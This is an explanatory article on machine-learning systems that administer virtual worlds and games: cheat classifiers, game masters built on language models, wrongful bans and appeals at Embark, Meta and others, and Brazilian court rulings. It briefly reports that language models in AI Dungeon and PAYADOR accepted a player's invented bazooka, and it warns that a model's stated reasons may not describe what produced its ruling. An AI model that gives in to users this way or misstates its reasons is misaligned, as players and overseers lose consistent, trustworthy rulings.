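# AI Systems as Administrators and Game Masters of Simulated Worlds

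## What the administrator of a virtual world does, and what changes when a model does it

A virtual world is a computer-run environment that many people can enter at once and that is still there when they come back. People act in it through characters, or avatars. Examples include World of Warcraft, a fantasy game of monsters and quests, and Second Life, whose users mostly build, trade and talk. The oldest, according to one of its two makers, is MUD ("Multi-User Dungeon"), a text-only game that Roy Trubshaw and Richard Bartle began as undergraduates in the late 1970s.

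The operator of a virtual world is the company or group that owns and runs its servers. The administrator is the person or machine that enforces the world's rules and can change, restrict or remove what is in it. A resident is anyone who regularly uses the world and is subject to its administrator; in a game, the usual word is "player". Machine-learning systems now do a growing part of the administrator's work, which raises the question of what residents can do when they think a decision is wrong.

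### Four powers

An administrator sets the rules, runs events, judges conduct and punishes. These four powers can be divided, but Bartle held all of them in MUD. *Virtual Worldliness* (Bartle, 2005) candidly describes how he used them.

Bartle (2006), in *Why Governments aren’t Gods and Gods aren’t Governments*, points out that a developer who wants no theft can write ownership into the code, so that a character can pick up only what is its own or unclaimed, or can leave theft possible and ban it in the licence agreement. Coded ownership needs no enforcement, because it is part of the world's physics and players cannot break it. A ban in the licence needs someone to notice the theft and act on it. Power over the physics is the deeper of the two, and it is why Bartle thinks developers resemble gods more than governments, which people can disobey or depose. He once added a rabbit to MUD for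 a puzzle, knowing that this would stop a player whose character was already named Rabbit from playing. The player accepted a new name, but Bartle would have added the rabbit even if the player had refused.

A game master is the person or system that runs events in a virtual world. The game master decides and narrates what happens next, such as whether a monster attacks the town or what lies behind a door. The game master also rules on the outcome of players' actions, such as whether a leap succeeds.

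An administrator has to judge behavior that the code permits but that may still be antisocial. A player who blocks a doorway may be keeping a thief away from a wounded friend, or may only want to annoy someone who is trying to get in. Bartle wrote that software could not catch the antisocial kind without artificial intelligence techniques "yet to be invented", so he judged these cases himself, usually by talking to the offender.

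Bartle had a command named FOD, short for "Finger of Death", which disintegrated the characters of players who would not listen. Some players had argued that anything the code allowed was legitimate, including swearing. Bartle replied that the code also allowed him to obliterate them.

He defends this concentration of power, including the power to make up rules after the event. A programming change might unexpectedly let axes cut down trees, which the designers like, and also let one rare magic axe cut through the walls of castle treasuries, which they don't. If the designers aren't allowed to call the second an exploit and take back the loot, rank in the game stops meaning anything. The argument is strong for unforeseen tricks in a competitive game but much weaker for ordinary misconduct such as harassment, which an administrator can foresee and forbid in advance.

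### The people who did the job

Human game masters came before virtual worlds. Around 1971, Dave Arneson and his friends in Minneapolis were playing games in which a character could try anything because dice and a referee decided the result, as DM David recounts in *The Movies and Stories than Inspired Dave Arneson to Invent the Dungeon Crawl*. One of these games led to Dungeons & Dragons, published in 1974. The referee built the world beforehand and managed it during play. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Gamemaster*, some referees saw themselves as neutral and tried to work out what would really happen, while others steered events towards a better story or a fairer challenge. In either case, players who disliked a ruling could argue with the referee in person.

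MUD and its successors had "wizards", players with special powers. That worked while the worlds were small. Bartle adds in a footnote that his habit of speaking to each offender would not have worked so well with tens of thousands of them.

The commercial worlds of the late 1990s did have numbers like that, and they turned to volunteers. Ultima Online, a role-playing game from Origin Systems, had about 500 of them in 2000. Salon's *Volunteer revolt* (2000) describes a minimum of six hours a week, in fixed two-hour shifts, answering questions and guiding newcomers in return for free accounts and trinkets for their characters. Volunteers had to sign Origin's *Counselor Terms of Service* before the company gave them their special commands. Peter (2000), a contributor to a developers' mailing list, noted in *End of volunteers?* that volunteers across the big games of the time also helped settle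 disputes. Catherine Reab, who managed a team of 90 and worked up to 40 hours a week, sued Origin and its owner, Electronic Arts, along with two other former counselors, arguing that they had effectively been employees. Electronic Arts later ended most of these programmes in North America and Europe. An Origin representative told the blogger Lum the Mad that the lawsuit had not driven the decision (*EA TO VOLUNTEERS*).

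Paid staff were the alternative, and they were expensive. In 2009 Blizzard, the maker of World of Warcraft, told a developers' conference how large its teams were. Engadget's *AGDC09* (2009) lists 37 game designers and 2,056 game masters for nearly 12 million players, or one game master to about 5,800 players. The four powers had also become much more separate since MUD, with a few dozen people setting the rules and more than fifty times as many dealing with the residents. GamesIndustry.biz's *Blizzard reveals full scale of World of Warcraft operation* puts the whole operation at some 4,600 people, so game masters made up nearly half of it. Operators therefore had an obvious reason to hand the game masters' work to software if they could.

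### Three kinds of model

Three kinds of machine-learning model now take over parts of the job, and they take over different parts.

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, such as "violation" or "no violation". The input may be a voice clip, a line of chat or a player's telemetry, which is the data a game collects automatically about inputs, movements and software. Developers train the classifier on labeled examples. It usually outputs a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers action against the player. The shooter ARC Raiders uses machine learning this way to detect cheats, and people handle appeals. A classifier takes over the work of judging players, and also of punishing them when its score triggers an automatic ban.

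A language model produces text, so it can interpret a rule, narrate a scene or decide a case. *PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game master built around one. The program keeps a world state, which records facts such as where each character is, what they carry and which doors are locked. Each turn, it uses this record to describe, in simple sentences, what the player can see or reach. It then sends that description and what the player typed to Google's Gemini model, with instructions and worked examples. Gemini returns a list of changes to the world, and the program applies them to the record.

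The arrangement exists because language models tend to give players what they ask for. In AI Dungeon, a commercial game that runs on such a model, a player with only a pistol and a police badge reached for a bazooka and was told there was none. When the player insisted that it was in the right pocket of the bag, the game let the player find it there. In a similar test of PAYADOR, Gemini also accepted an imaginary bazooka, but the program checked the inventory, found no bazooka and left the world state unchanged. In another test, however, the program failed to stop the player from walking into a locked kitchen without a key.

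A world model, such as Genie 4, operates at a lower level and produces the physics itself. It is a neural network that generates the next moment of the environment from what came before and what the user does. In MUD, a wall was solid because a programmer had written code that made it solid. A generated world need not contain any such code, and a wall stays solid as long as the network keeps generating images in which nobody passes through it.

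### Two ways to judge wrongly

A system that judges conduct can find a violation that did not occur (a false positive) or miss one that did (a false negative). Both mistakes are older than machine learning. AOL's profanity filter once blocked the name of the English town of Scunthorpe because of four letters inside it. Bartle mentions this as a puzzle with no clean answer, because if the filter allows the name, people will start to use it as a swear word. *Play of State*, an essay on how developers govern online games, lists respellings that a filter misses, including words with spaces between the letters.

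Setting a classifier to act on lower scores catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. In a hypothetical game with a million players, of whom 1% cheat, a classifier that catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest players would flag 9,500 cheats and 4,950 honest players. About a third of the accused would be innocent, and that share would be higher if cheating were rarer. An operator that reports only the percentage of honest players it classifies correctly therefore gives an accused player little idea of how likely the accusation is to be wrong.

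### The owner behind the administrator

When a model administers a world, a company still owns the servers. In early 2026 Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook, a discussion site whose users are AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf). Moltbook is a forum with no simulated space, but it separates the administrator from the operator unusually clearly. Schlicht, the operator, said that he had handed control to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which became the administrator. Euronews (2026) reported that the agent made the announcements, welcomed newcomers and moderated the conversation. When security researchers found that a misconfigured database had exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* treated the site's problems as Schlicht's to fix, and it is hard to see who else could have been held responsible.

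Human administrators had faced the same gap decades earlier. In December 1992 the wizards of LambdaMOO, a text world built largely by its residents, announced that they would stop making social decisions and serve only as technicians. Residents got petitions and arbitration. According to Stanford's *The Government of LambdaMoo*, penalties ranged from community service to deletion of a character. Three and a half years later the wizards abandoned this policy in a notice that survives in a forum thread, *Shutdown-petition*, calling the ideal impossible because no clear line separates technical decisions from social ones. Bartle argues that the residents' power was illusory because the administrators still chose whether to carry out their decisions.

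In *Horses and the user-governed world*, the designer Raph Koster argues that such people do not go away because software has faults that someone must repair, servers are in a particular place, and somebody has to pay for them. An AI administrator removes none of these reasons, so a resident who wins an argument with the model may still need the company to act on it.

### Four tests of accountability

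Four tests determine whether residents can hold an administrator to account: whether they can know the rule, learn the reasons for a decision, contest it through an appeal, and get it reversed. An appeal is a request that a person or another system review the decision. The last two tests are separate because an operator can read every appeal without ever lifting a ban.

The demand is old. *Declaring the Rights of Players* (Koster, 2000) sets out a "Declaration of the Rights of Avatars" as a thought experiment, with nineteen articles modelled on the French declaration of 1789 and the American Bill of Rights. It gives a community the right to know the standards by which its administrators use their power. Administrators may punish someone only under a code of conduct that was public before the offence, except for attacks on the hardware or software itself, and every administrator owes the community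 an account of his administration. These articles cover the rule and, more loosely, the reasons. The declaration barely addresses contesting or reversing a decision. No article provides for an appeal, and an accused avatar must "submit without delay".

Koster showed a draft to other administrators, and many disliked it. One objected that the servers are somebody's property. Another asked why the creator of a place of entertainment should owe anything to people merely because they had chosen to become attached to it. Both objections rest on the idea that an unhappy player can leave. Koster had already rejected this idea in his preamble, and Bartle, who had used the same excuse himself, came to agree in part, conceding that a player whose friends are all in one world may feel unable to quit it. The possibility of leaving restrains an administrator only to the extent that residents can leave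 easily, and leaving is hardest for those who have been there longest.

### What is new about a model

Human administrators often failed these tests. Bartle wrote in 2006 that developers routinely punished players without trial, sometimes for no apparent good reason. Using a model as the administrator creates other difficulties, which affect some of the tests more than others.

A classifier's rule may exist only as trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network. An operator can publish a policy against harassment, but the classifier applies whatever pattern separated the labelled examples, and nobody can read that pattern from the weights as they would read a written clause. The published rule and the rule actually applied can therefore differ without anyone intending it. Bartle's unwritten rules were vague too, but a player could ask him what he had meant. A language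 model can work from a written rule and give a reason on request, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the ruling.

A human game master saw the disputes that someone brought to him, while a classifier can score every match and every sentence. This catches offenders who once escaped notice, which helps the people they tormented. But more judgments also produce more false positives, and if people hear the appeals, the number of reviewers does not automatically grow to match.

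A new version of a model can change every decision at once. World of Warcraft's 2,056 game masters must have disagreed with one another, but they could not all change their minds together. Designers have always altered worlds over players' objections, and Bartle advises them to explain a change beforehand. A designer who weakens a class of fighter knows which class is affected, but an operator that installs a retrained model may not know which decisions will change until residents complain. Updates can therefore reduce consistency, which means giving the same decision on the same facts across repeated runs, rewordings and model versions.

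The operator may not even control when the model changes, since the model can belong to another company, as Gemini does in PAYADOR. Góngora and colleagues publish their code with a note on the few changes needed to use a different language model. Changing the model effectively gives the player a new game master. Unless somebody keeps an audit log, with a lasting record of each decision and the rule, evidence and model version behind it, no one could later establish which model made a disputed ruling.

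## ARC Raiders: cheat detection by machine learning, with appeals to people

ARC Raiders is an online shooter in which players leave an underground shelter to gather loot while hostile robots and other players try to kill them. Players who die on the way home can lose their equipment for good, so a cheater can undo many hours of an honest player's work. Embark Studios, a company in Stockholm, released the game in October 2025 and had sold more than 14 million copies by March 2026, according to an interview on the website of Unreal Engine (2026), the software Embark used to build the game.

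Embark's *Ensuring Fair Play*, published on 7 May 2026, explains how the company detects cheats and handles appeals from banned players, though it deliberately leaves out some details. Embark writes the rules, software looks for players who break them, and only Embark's staff can lift a ban.

### From detection to ban

The kernel is the core of an operating system such as Windows. It controls the computer's memory and hardware, and what every other program can see and do. Ordinary programs, including games, have far fewer permissions and cannot freely inspect other programs. Kernel-level anti-cheat software has the kernel's permissions, so it can check what else is running and whether anything is interfering with the game. Embark says this is necessary because most commercial cheats also operate at the kernel level.

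In May the kernel-level software was Easy Anti-Cheat, which many other games also use. Embark was already testing a replacement or addition, and Insider Gaming reported that it began giving some players Denuvo Anti-Cheat on 19 May. GamesRadar+'s *Embark promises to get stricter with Arc Raiders bans* reports that by the end of September Embark was describing its kernel-level protection as Denuvo's.

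Embark's other main method uses models trained to recognize cheating from how people play, based on a constant flow of telemetry from the player's mouse, keyboard or controller. Embark has worked on this with an outside firm, Anybrain, from the start, and considers the result one of its most effective tools. It also uses several other layers of detection, which it keeps secret.

A kernel-level check that finds a known cheat program running leaves little room for dispute, whereas a pattern of mouse movements is only more or less suspicious. In February, Embark acknowledged that behavioral detection does not always give the instant certainty of a software check, according to PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders promises severe repercussions for cheating*. Its penalties at the time reflected this, with strong detections bringing an immediate permanent ban and other offenders getting a temporary suspension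 and one chance to behave, according to GamesRadar+'s *It's an ongoing fight and we're committed*.

On 30 September, Embark stopped giving cheaters a second chance. It called its earlier approach "overly cautious" and said it would permanently ban any account caught using cheats. GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Developer Warns of "No Second Chances"* quotes the new rules, under which Embark also permanently bans any account that has ever been associated with a banned copy of the game. This makes it harder for cheaters to return under a new name. It also makes a mistake much more harmful, since one wrong detection could lead to bans for a whole family that shared a copy.

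### Accessibility devices and intent

Some disabled players cannot use an ordinary mouse or controller, so they play with special equipment such as large buttons or adapters. Official devices are expensive, and many of these players buy lesser-known hardware that does the same job. The same hardware can give other players an unfair advantage, so Embark would leave room for cheats if it ignored the hardware, but a ban would shut out people who need it.

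Embark answers that "the signal we care about is intent". It says its systems analyze telemetry and "communication patterns" to tell legitimate use from abuse, but doesn't explain what communication patterns are. Telemetry only records what the device sent to the game, so a model can infer intent from it only if people who need a device play differently from people who abuse it. A disabled player who is very good at shooting may look a lot like a cheat. A classifier does not ask players what they are doing, as Bartle did to settle such questions in MUD.

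The models are probably least accurate on the cheaper devices. Embark says it can detect official devices accurately because they are common, while Anybrain is still learning about other hardware. If the models are less accurate on cheaper devices, players who cannot afford an official one run a higher risk of a wrongful ban.

An overall error rate could hide this problem. Suppose that 5,000 players out of a million use unofficial devices and that the models wrongly flag 5% of them. That would be terrible for this group, but the 250 false flags would add only about 0.025 percentage points to the false-positive rate for all honest players. To find the problem, Embark would have to measure the error rate for device users separately. It may well do so, but it has published neither that rate nor an overall one.

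### A detector with published results

*XGUARDIAN*, a paper by Zhang, Sun and Qian for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, reports figures for a detector that also judges players by how they play. It finds aim-assist cheats, which aim for the player or reveal where opponents are. The detector runs on the game's server after a match and relies mainly on the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view, taken from the match recording.

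The system extracts about a second and a half of data around each kill. From the two angles, it calculates how fast the player's aim was moving, how sharply it accelerated or slowed, and how its direction changed. A neural network scores short, overlapping stretches of this movement. The system then averages the scores over all the player's kills in the match and passes them to another classifier, which classifies the player as a cheater or not. Another component calculates how much each measurement raised or lowered the score, so that a human reviewer can go straight to the suspicious moments.

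Zhang and colleagues built it to fix several weaknesses of earlier systems. Many of those ran on the player's own computer, where a cheat may tamper with them, and most had been tested only on small, artificial data sets, including one study with 14 hired players. HAWK, the strongest earlier system to run on a server, depended on details of a single game, and none of the earlier detectors of this kind could explain a decision. The researchers also criticize commercial kernel-level software because its deep access to a computer puts privacy and security at risk, and because it relies heavily on lists of known cheats, which don't include new ones. Telemetry models like Embark's partly address the problem of new cheats.

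Their own data came from 5EPlay, a commercial platform for the shooter Counter-Strike 2. It covered 5,486 players, including 350 cheaters, and people had checked every label by hand. The best published result is a recall of 90.7% with a false-positive rate of 4.1%. Recall normally means the share of cheaters that a system catches, so the system appears to catch about nine cheaters in ten and wrongly flag about one honest player in 25.

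That reading is wrong, because the paper averages each figure over cheaters and honest players together, weighted by group size. Honest players made up about 94% of the sample, so they largely determine the averages. According to the appendix, recall calculated this way equals accuracy, the share of all players whom the system classified correctly. In the results tables, the false-positive rate always equals one minus the precision. Precision normally means the share of flagged players who really cheated.

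The detection and false-positive rates can be calculated from the other published numbers. In the best run, the system caught about 100 of 108 cheaters (93%) and flagged about 160 of 1,711 honest players (9.5%). In the run the paper treats as standard, it caught only about three-quarters of the cheaters and flagged about 10% of honest players. In both runs, most of the flagged players were honest.

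Zhang and colleagues argue that no ban should rest on a detector alone, since players have paid for items tied to their accounts. In their design, the system picks out recordings for trained reviewers, a ban requires several reviewers to agree, and a separate team hears any appeal.

In a small trial of this review, four experienced reviewers each judged six players, some with the system's explanations and some without. Two of the six were honest players whom the system had wrongly flagged. The reviewers made one mistake in 24 decisions, in a case without the explanations. Two reviewers were less confident when the explanations implicated an innocent player, though they still cleared that player. Four reviewers are too few to settle whether flagging by a machine biases people.

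Embark guarantees human review only after the ban. GameBrief's *ARC Raiders Anti-Cheat Update and October 8 Details* (2026) summarizes the September statement as putting a person in the loop "through appeals", although Embark also looks at videos and streams that clearly show cheating. A wrongly banned player therefore loses access first and must then appeal to get the human review that Zhang and colleagues would have put before the penalty.

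### How many banned players are innocent

In the same game of 1,000,000 players, of whom 1% cheat, a more careful detector might catch 90% of cheaters and wrongly flag only 0.1% of honest players. If the operator bans everyone it flags, it makes 9,000 correct bans and 990 wrong ones, so 9.9% of the banned players are innocent. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be 99 wrong bans, and about 1.1% of the banned players would be innocent.

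In general, if $c$ is the share of players who cheat, $d$ the share of cheats the detector catches and $f$ the share of honest players it flags, then

$$\text{innocent share of bans} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+dc}.$$

If only 0.1% of the million players cheated, the detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate would ban 900 cheats and 999 honest players, so more than half of its bans would be wrong. As a studio drives cheats out of its game, a larger share of its bans will be wrong if the detector stays the same.

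The formula also shows why Zhang and colleagues need their reviewers. If 1% of players cheated, the system would flag about 9,300 cheaters and 94,000 honest players at the rates from their best run.

These rates are per player, and a game that tests people after every match can wrongly flag an honest player many times. If each match carried an independent 0.1% risk of a false flag, about 9.5% of honest players would have at least one flag after 100 matches. Embark tries to prevent this by analyzing behavior over several instances before it acts, according to GameBrief. This is very effective against chance errors if they are independent, because even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest matches would have only a one-in-a-million chance of flagging all of any given three matches.

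Errors are often not independent from one match to the next. If a disabled player uses the same unusual device in every match, a model that misjudges it once will probably do so again, and more data will make the system more confident in the same mistake. Errors can also arrive all at once. In November 2026, an update to another shooter, Apex Legends, wrongly banned about 1,000 players (Kicevski, 2026, *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error*).

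Nobody outside Embark can put real numbers into the formula for ARC Raiders, because the May statement gives no false-positive rate and no count of bans, appeals or successful appeals.

### The appeal

To appeal, a banned player logs in to Embark's support site, chooses the category for in-game bans, and enters the error message and any relevant context. In May Embark said a person on its team reviews every appeal. It also said its agents have to send pre-written replies "in order to maintain consistency", and conceded that players may find these frustrating.

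Pre-written replies make the wording consistent, but two reviewers could still reach opposite conclusions about the same evidence. The replies also prevent players from checking Embark's promise of human review, since a careful rejection and an automatic one would look the same. PCGamesN's *Arc Raiders studio confirms AI anti-cheat is tracking player behavior*, which is generally friendly to the system, describes a human as "allegedly" always involved.

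Players also have to argue their case without knowing the evidence. Embark's *Ban and Enforcement Policy*, last updated in February, says the company tells players the reason for a ban once they appeal but gives no specific details of what caused it. Embark warns that outside software can trigger a violation even when the player did not mean it to interact with the game. It publishes no complete list of safe programs and advises players to avoid any they are unsure about. According to *Embark Studios Addresses Cheaters* (Taylor-Hill, 2026), Tom van Dijck of Embark told a developers' conference in August that innocent programs such as OBS, which people use to record and stream their play, make real cheats harder to identify.

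An honest player who is banned might stream with OBS, use an adapter because of a hand injury, and have once shot unusually well for an evening. Any of these could explain the ban. Without knowing which match or what kind of check led to it, the player has to guess what to explain in an appeal. A reviewer can spot some mistakes without the player's help, but is unlikely to know about the injury.

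Under the February policy, players cannot appeal a hardware ban, which blocks a computer as well as an account. Embark reserved these bans for serious cases at the time, but it has since lowered the threshold. GameBrief reports that Embark wants to ban almost all systems caught running cheat software. Unless the policy changes, many more players will receive bans they cannot appeal.

Embark may ban too many players to review properly even the appeals it accepts. In August, Gąsior (2026), in *ARC Raiders ma spory problem z oszustami*, reported that the game was banning well over ten thousand players a day, though this figure needs some caution because it comes from a single outlet. If there were 10,000 bans a day, one in ten led to an appeal and each appeal took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 167 hours every day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Takahashi (2026), in *ARC Raiders makes push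 to stop cheating ahead of October 8 update*, estimates that about 120 people work on the whole game. Embark could hire more reviewers or spend less time on each case, and players could not tell which it had done.

### The players' complaints and the case for secrecy

Many players said that Embark had banned them for no reason, according to FRVR's *ARC Raiders' "AI anti-cheat" under fire amid cheating concerns*. These claims are weak evidence, because guilty players have every reason to say the same. Others complained that too many cheaters were escaping punishment. The streamer Ninja called the developers "clueless" for thinking that an AI system could cover everything, and in January players had criticized an earlier scheme of escalating penalties as too soft, Insider Gaming reported.

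Embark has responded to victims of cheating with harsher bans, and to players who say they were wrongly banned with an assurance that people review appeals. But harsher enforcement with the same detector also means more wrongful bans. Victims of cheating are also easier to believe, since they can often show a recording of what happened, while a wrongly banned player has no such proof. An operator that responds to public anger will therefore tend to become stricter.

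Aleksander Grøndal, the game's executive producer, also addressed the complaint that Embark says too little. He wrote in September that some of the silence was intentional, because sharing too much about the anti-cheat systems "can make it easier for cheaters to adapt", and that it did not mean Embark was indifferent.

His argument is strong. Cheat makers run a business and change their products when Embark improves its defenses. They can get banned on purpose or collect their customers' ban notices, so if Embark told every banned player which check had caught them, cheat makers would learn which checks their products need to evade. Embark also cannot give the details only to innocent players, because at that stage it does not know who they are.

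But the argument is much stronger for some information than for the rest. The exact sign Embark uses to recognize a cheat program is valuable to the program's maker and of little use to an honest player. Knowing the date of the match, or whether the problem was software or aim, would help an honest player a great deal. It would also help a cheat maker, though less, and Embark could reduce that help further by delaying bans after the play that caused them.

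*XGUARDIAN* is some evidence that behavioral detection can still work when its methods are public. Zhang and colleagues published their code and data, arguing that a cheater who plays exactly like an honest person gains little from cheating. They also tested the system on 22 cheaters whose play was close to honest players' on at least one measure, and it caught 18. Those cheaters had not studied the system, however, so the test did not measure how well it would work after cheat makers had studied it.

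Ban and appeal totals are the hardest information to justify keeping secret. Embark could publish how many players it bans, how many appeal and how many bans it lifts, with a separate count for users of accessibility devices. Cheat makers would learn almost nothing from these totals about how to change their software.

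## Wrongful bans in 2026 and the right to reasons and human review

Operators seldom admit to banning someone by mistake, but several did in 2026 and explained the causes, which banned players normally never learn. Surprisingly few of the mistakes clearly came from a model misjudging how someone played or what they wrote.

### Errors in games and on Discord

Around the start of September, RICOCHET, the anti-cheat system of Activision's military shooter series Call of Duty, banned the professional player FormaL during a beta (a public test before a game's release). His team, OpTic, complained on social media that he had lost his account for playing too well. The game's community managers quickly lifted the ban and then investigated it. In their reply, quoted in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player* (Parreno, 2026), they blamed "a unique overlap between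 separate detections" and said the RICOCHET team was still working on its thresholds.

Operators combine detections to avoid this kind of mistake, but a second check helps little unless its errors are independent of the first one's. If both respond to the same thing, such as exceptionally good aim, professionals are the honest players most likely to trigger both. Activision uses machine learning in parts of RICOCHET, but it did not say in its reply whether either of these detections was a trained model.

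In October 2024 Activision acknowledged that someone had exploited a weakness in RICOCHET and that this had affected a small number of legitimate accounts. The claim Parreno repeats, that the RICOCHET team had never before admitted a false ban, therefore isn't quite right. A hacker claimed to have got honest players banned by sending them messages containing words that RICOCHET searched for in a computer's memory, a kind of fault that can occur without machine learning.

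The roughly 1,000 wrongful bans in Apex Legends came from a single detection in the update of 18 November. Respawn, the game's developer, switched the detection off and had reversed every ban tied to it by the next day, according to Kicevski. Respawn did not identify the detection. A separate fault in Respawn's hardware bans wrongly flagged certain devices. This made it harder to help players whose accounts had been taken over by cheaters, because the cheaters' hardware bans stayed on those accounts.

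Discord, a chat service that many players use, had a larger failure. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, put the number of erroneous bans at around 8,200 on 7 July. The bans had begun in May, more than a month before the problem became public. She attributes them to a bug, but a model that works as designed can also misjudge someone, with the same result for the person who loses the account.

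In WARDOGS, a new shooter from the studio Bulkhead, a well-known streamer reported a cheater and received a permanent ban himself. The game's anti-cheat system combines AI detection with a visual check by staff. In *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*, yasimas (2026) reports that the moderator, not the AI, mixed up the two players. Bulkhead soon withdrew the ban, and its chief executive apologized. Zhang and colleagues recommend human review before a ban for their own detector, but they also want several reviewers to agree, which would probably have kept one moderator's mistake from leading to a ban.

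None of these four cases is therefore good evidence that a machine-learning model misjudged an innocent person. In two of them the operator has not said what kind of detection failed, in another the failure was a bug, and in WARDOGS the AI was apparently right. The models may still misjudge people in ways that are harder to detect. A faulty update causes a sudden spike in bans that engineers can notice, while a model that is slightly unfair to an unusual group of players produces only scattered complaints, which look much like those from cheaters.

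### Meta's automated appeals

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went further than any of these operators by also using software to judge appeals. In March 2026 it announced that it would use AI more to decide which accounts broke its rules and to handle appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material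 after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success.

SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, describes how Meta disabled the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto resident, and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. When she appealed in September, Meta closed her case within minutes and barred her from appealing again. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed would give her human support, but a chatbot answered and closed her ticket. Nobody outside Meta knows why it disabled her accounts, but her case is evidence of a bad appeal process whether or not the ban was a mistake.

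Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts defended the company's new AI tools, telling the Times that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools, but they are still evidence about the appeals.

The 13% is also hard to interpret without knowing what Meta counted. If it is a reduction in the error rate per decision, and the software makes 20% more decisions than people did, the total number of mistakes rises by about 4%. According to SmarterArticles, Meta reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content produced on its platforms in a quarter. Yet in January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two in every ten enforcement actions may have been mistakes. Both can be true, because if Meta removed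 1% of all posts and a tenth of those removals were wrong, it would have wrongly removed 0.1% of all posts. Kaplan's figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed, because it estimates how likely the removal was to be a mistake. Meta has given neither figure for closed accounts.

Even if the first decisions did improve, appeals would still need to correct the wrong ones. Software can do that if it has new evidence or works differently from the system that made the ban. A similar model looking at the same hacked account will probably repeat the mistake, since nothing in the account's posts shows that somebody else wrote them. Rodney had documents and an explanation, and no one at Meta seems to have considered either until a journalist called.

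### Whether publicity won the reversals

Meta restored Rodney's accounts after the Times intervened. In 2025, Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, appealed within minutes and was refused. Meta restored her account only after ABC News contacted the company. FormaL had a famous team to complain for him, and the WARDOGS streamer had an audience. Parreno asks whether a player who doesn't stream would get a ban reversed the way FormaL did. Such a player probably wouldn't, or at least not as quickly.

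Respawn reversed about 1,000 Apex Legends bans, whether or not the players were famous. Once it had identified the faulty detection, it could find everyone banned by it and restore their accounts together. When a mistake affects a single player, somebody has to reopen that case, and a large audience gives the company a reason to do it.

However, the reported cases would make publicity look decisive even if appeals usually worked, because players who quietly win an appeal don't make the news. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, but the petition doesn't show how often appeals fail. Operators could show this by publishing how many bans they reverse after an ordinary appeal, how many after press contact, and how long each takes. Even when publicity works, it is a poor substitute for an appeals process. Meta restored one influencer's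 account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then restored the account again.

### Two judgments in Brazil

A banned player without an audience can sue. In November 2026 a Brazilian Battlefield 6 player, who posts on Reddit as Rychadv, said that he had sued the game's publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), and won.

A *Battlefield 6* player returned to the game after a long break and found a ban notice. *Battlefield 6 Player Sues EA for Allegedly Wrongfully Banning Their Account* (Co, 2026) quotes his complaint that EA answered his appeal with only three dots. EA later told him that the ban was for cheating. He is a lawyer, so he represented himself in a Juizado Especial Cível, a Brazilian small-claims court that is usually free for consumers. He submitted Windows system logs to show that no illegal software had been installed on his computer.

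The court declared the penalties of 28 July and 30 August void, according to WinFuture's *Permanentbann aufgehoben* (2026). It ordered EA to restore the player's account with all progress and purchases and to keep it open, though EA may ban him again if it proves a real violation. According to the player, the court ruled this way because EA had produced no solid evidence of cheating, which is not the same as finding him innocent. Logs from a player's own computer are weak evidence, because a good cheat is designed not to leave traces there, but they may be enough when the other side offers none.

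All of the reports rest on the player's Reddit posts. He shared an image of part of the ruling, in which the judge only "partially" grants his requests. He says the court awarded him damages and a fine worth about four times the price of the game, but WinFuture notes that the shared document does not show this. PCGURU's *Egy Battlefield 6-játékos beperelte az EA-t, és nyert* (2026) warns that readers have to rely on his word because EA has not commented.

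A judgment from Brasília is much better documented and explains the legal reasoning. Riot Games had permanently banned Felipe Sobrinho Pompilio, a law student, from its shooter Valorant for allegedly using cheat software, and its support staff sent him only generic replies. He sued and won, and an appeals panel upheld the decision in September 2026. Silva (2026), in *Jogador de Valorant ganha processo contra a Riot Games após ser banido*, quotes the ruling at length.

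Riot argued that the dispute needed a complex expert examination of the player's computer. Brazil's small-claims courts do not take cases of that kind, so accepting the argument would have ended the suit there. Riot also argued that its automated security system had detected a violation and that its terms of use allowed the ban. The panel rejected both points. Under Brazil's consumer code, Riot had to prove that the ban was lawful, which required only Riot's own records, not an examination of the computer. If an automated system had detected something, Riot had to produce the minimum technical records behind the ban, in a form that the court and the player could understand. It produced no audit logs or security reports linking the player to a specific violation.

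The panel also held that a company must give clear and verifiable reasons for a ban even when its terms of use permit it, and that stock replies breached the player's right to information. Riot had to restore the account and its items and pay R$1,404 in damages, the amount Pompilio had spent on the game. Pompilio denied using such a program and described himself as a very average player.

Embark's appeals process for ARC Raiders would probably fare badly under this reasoning, since its staff send pre-written replies and withhold the details of what triggered a ban. Embark could not justify this secrecy just by arguing that details help cheat makers, and would have to show a court something more.

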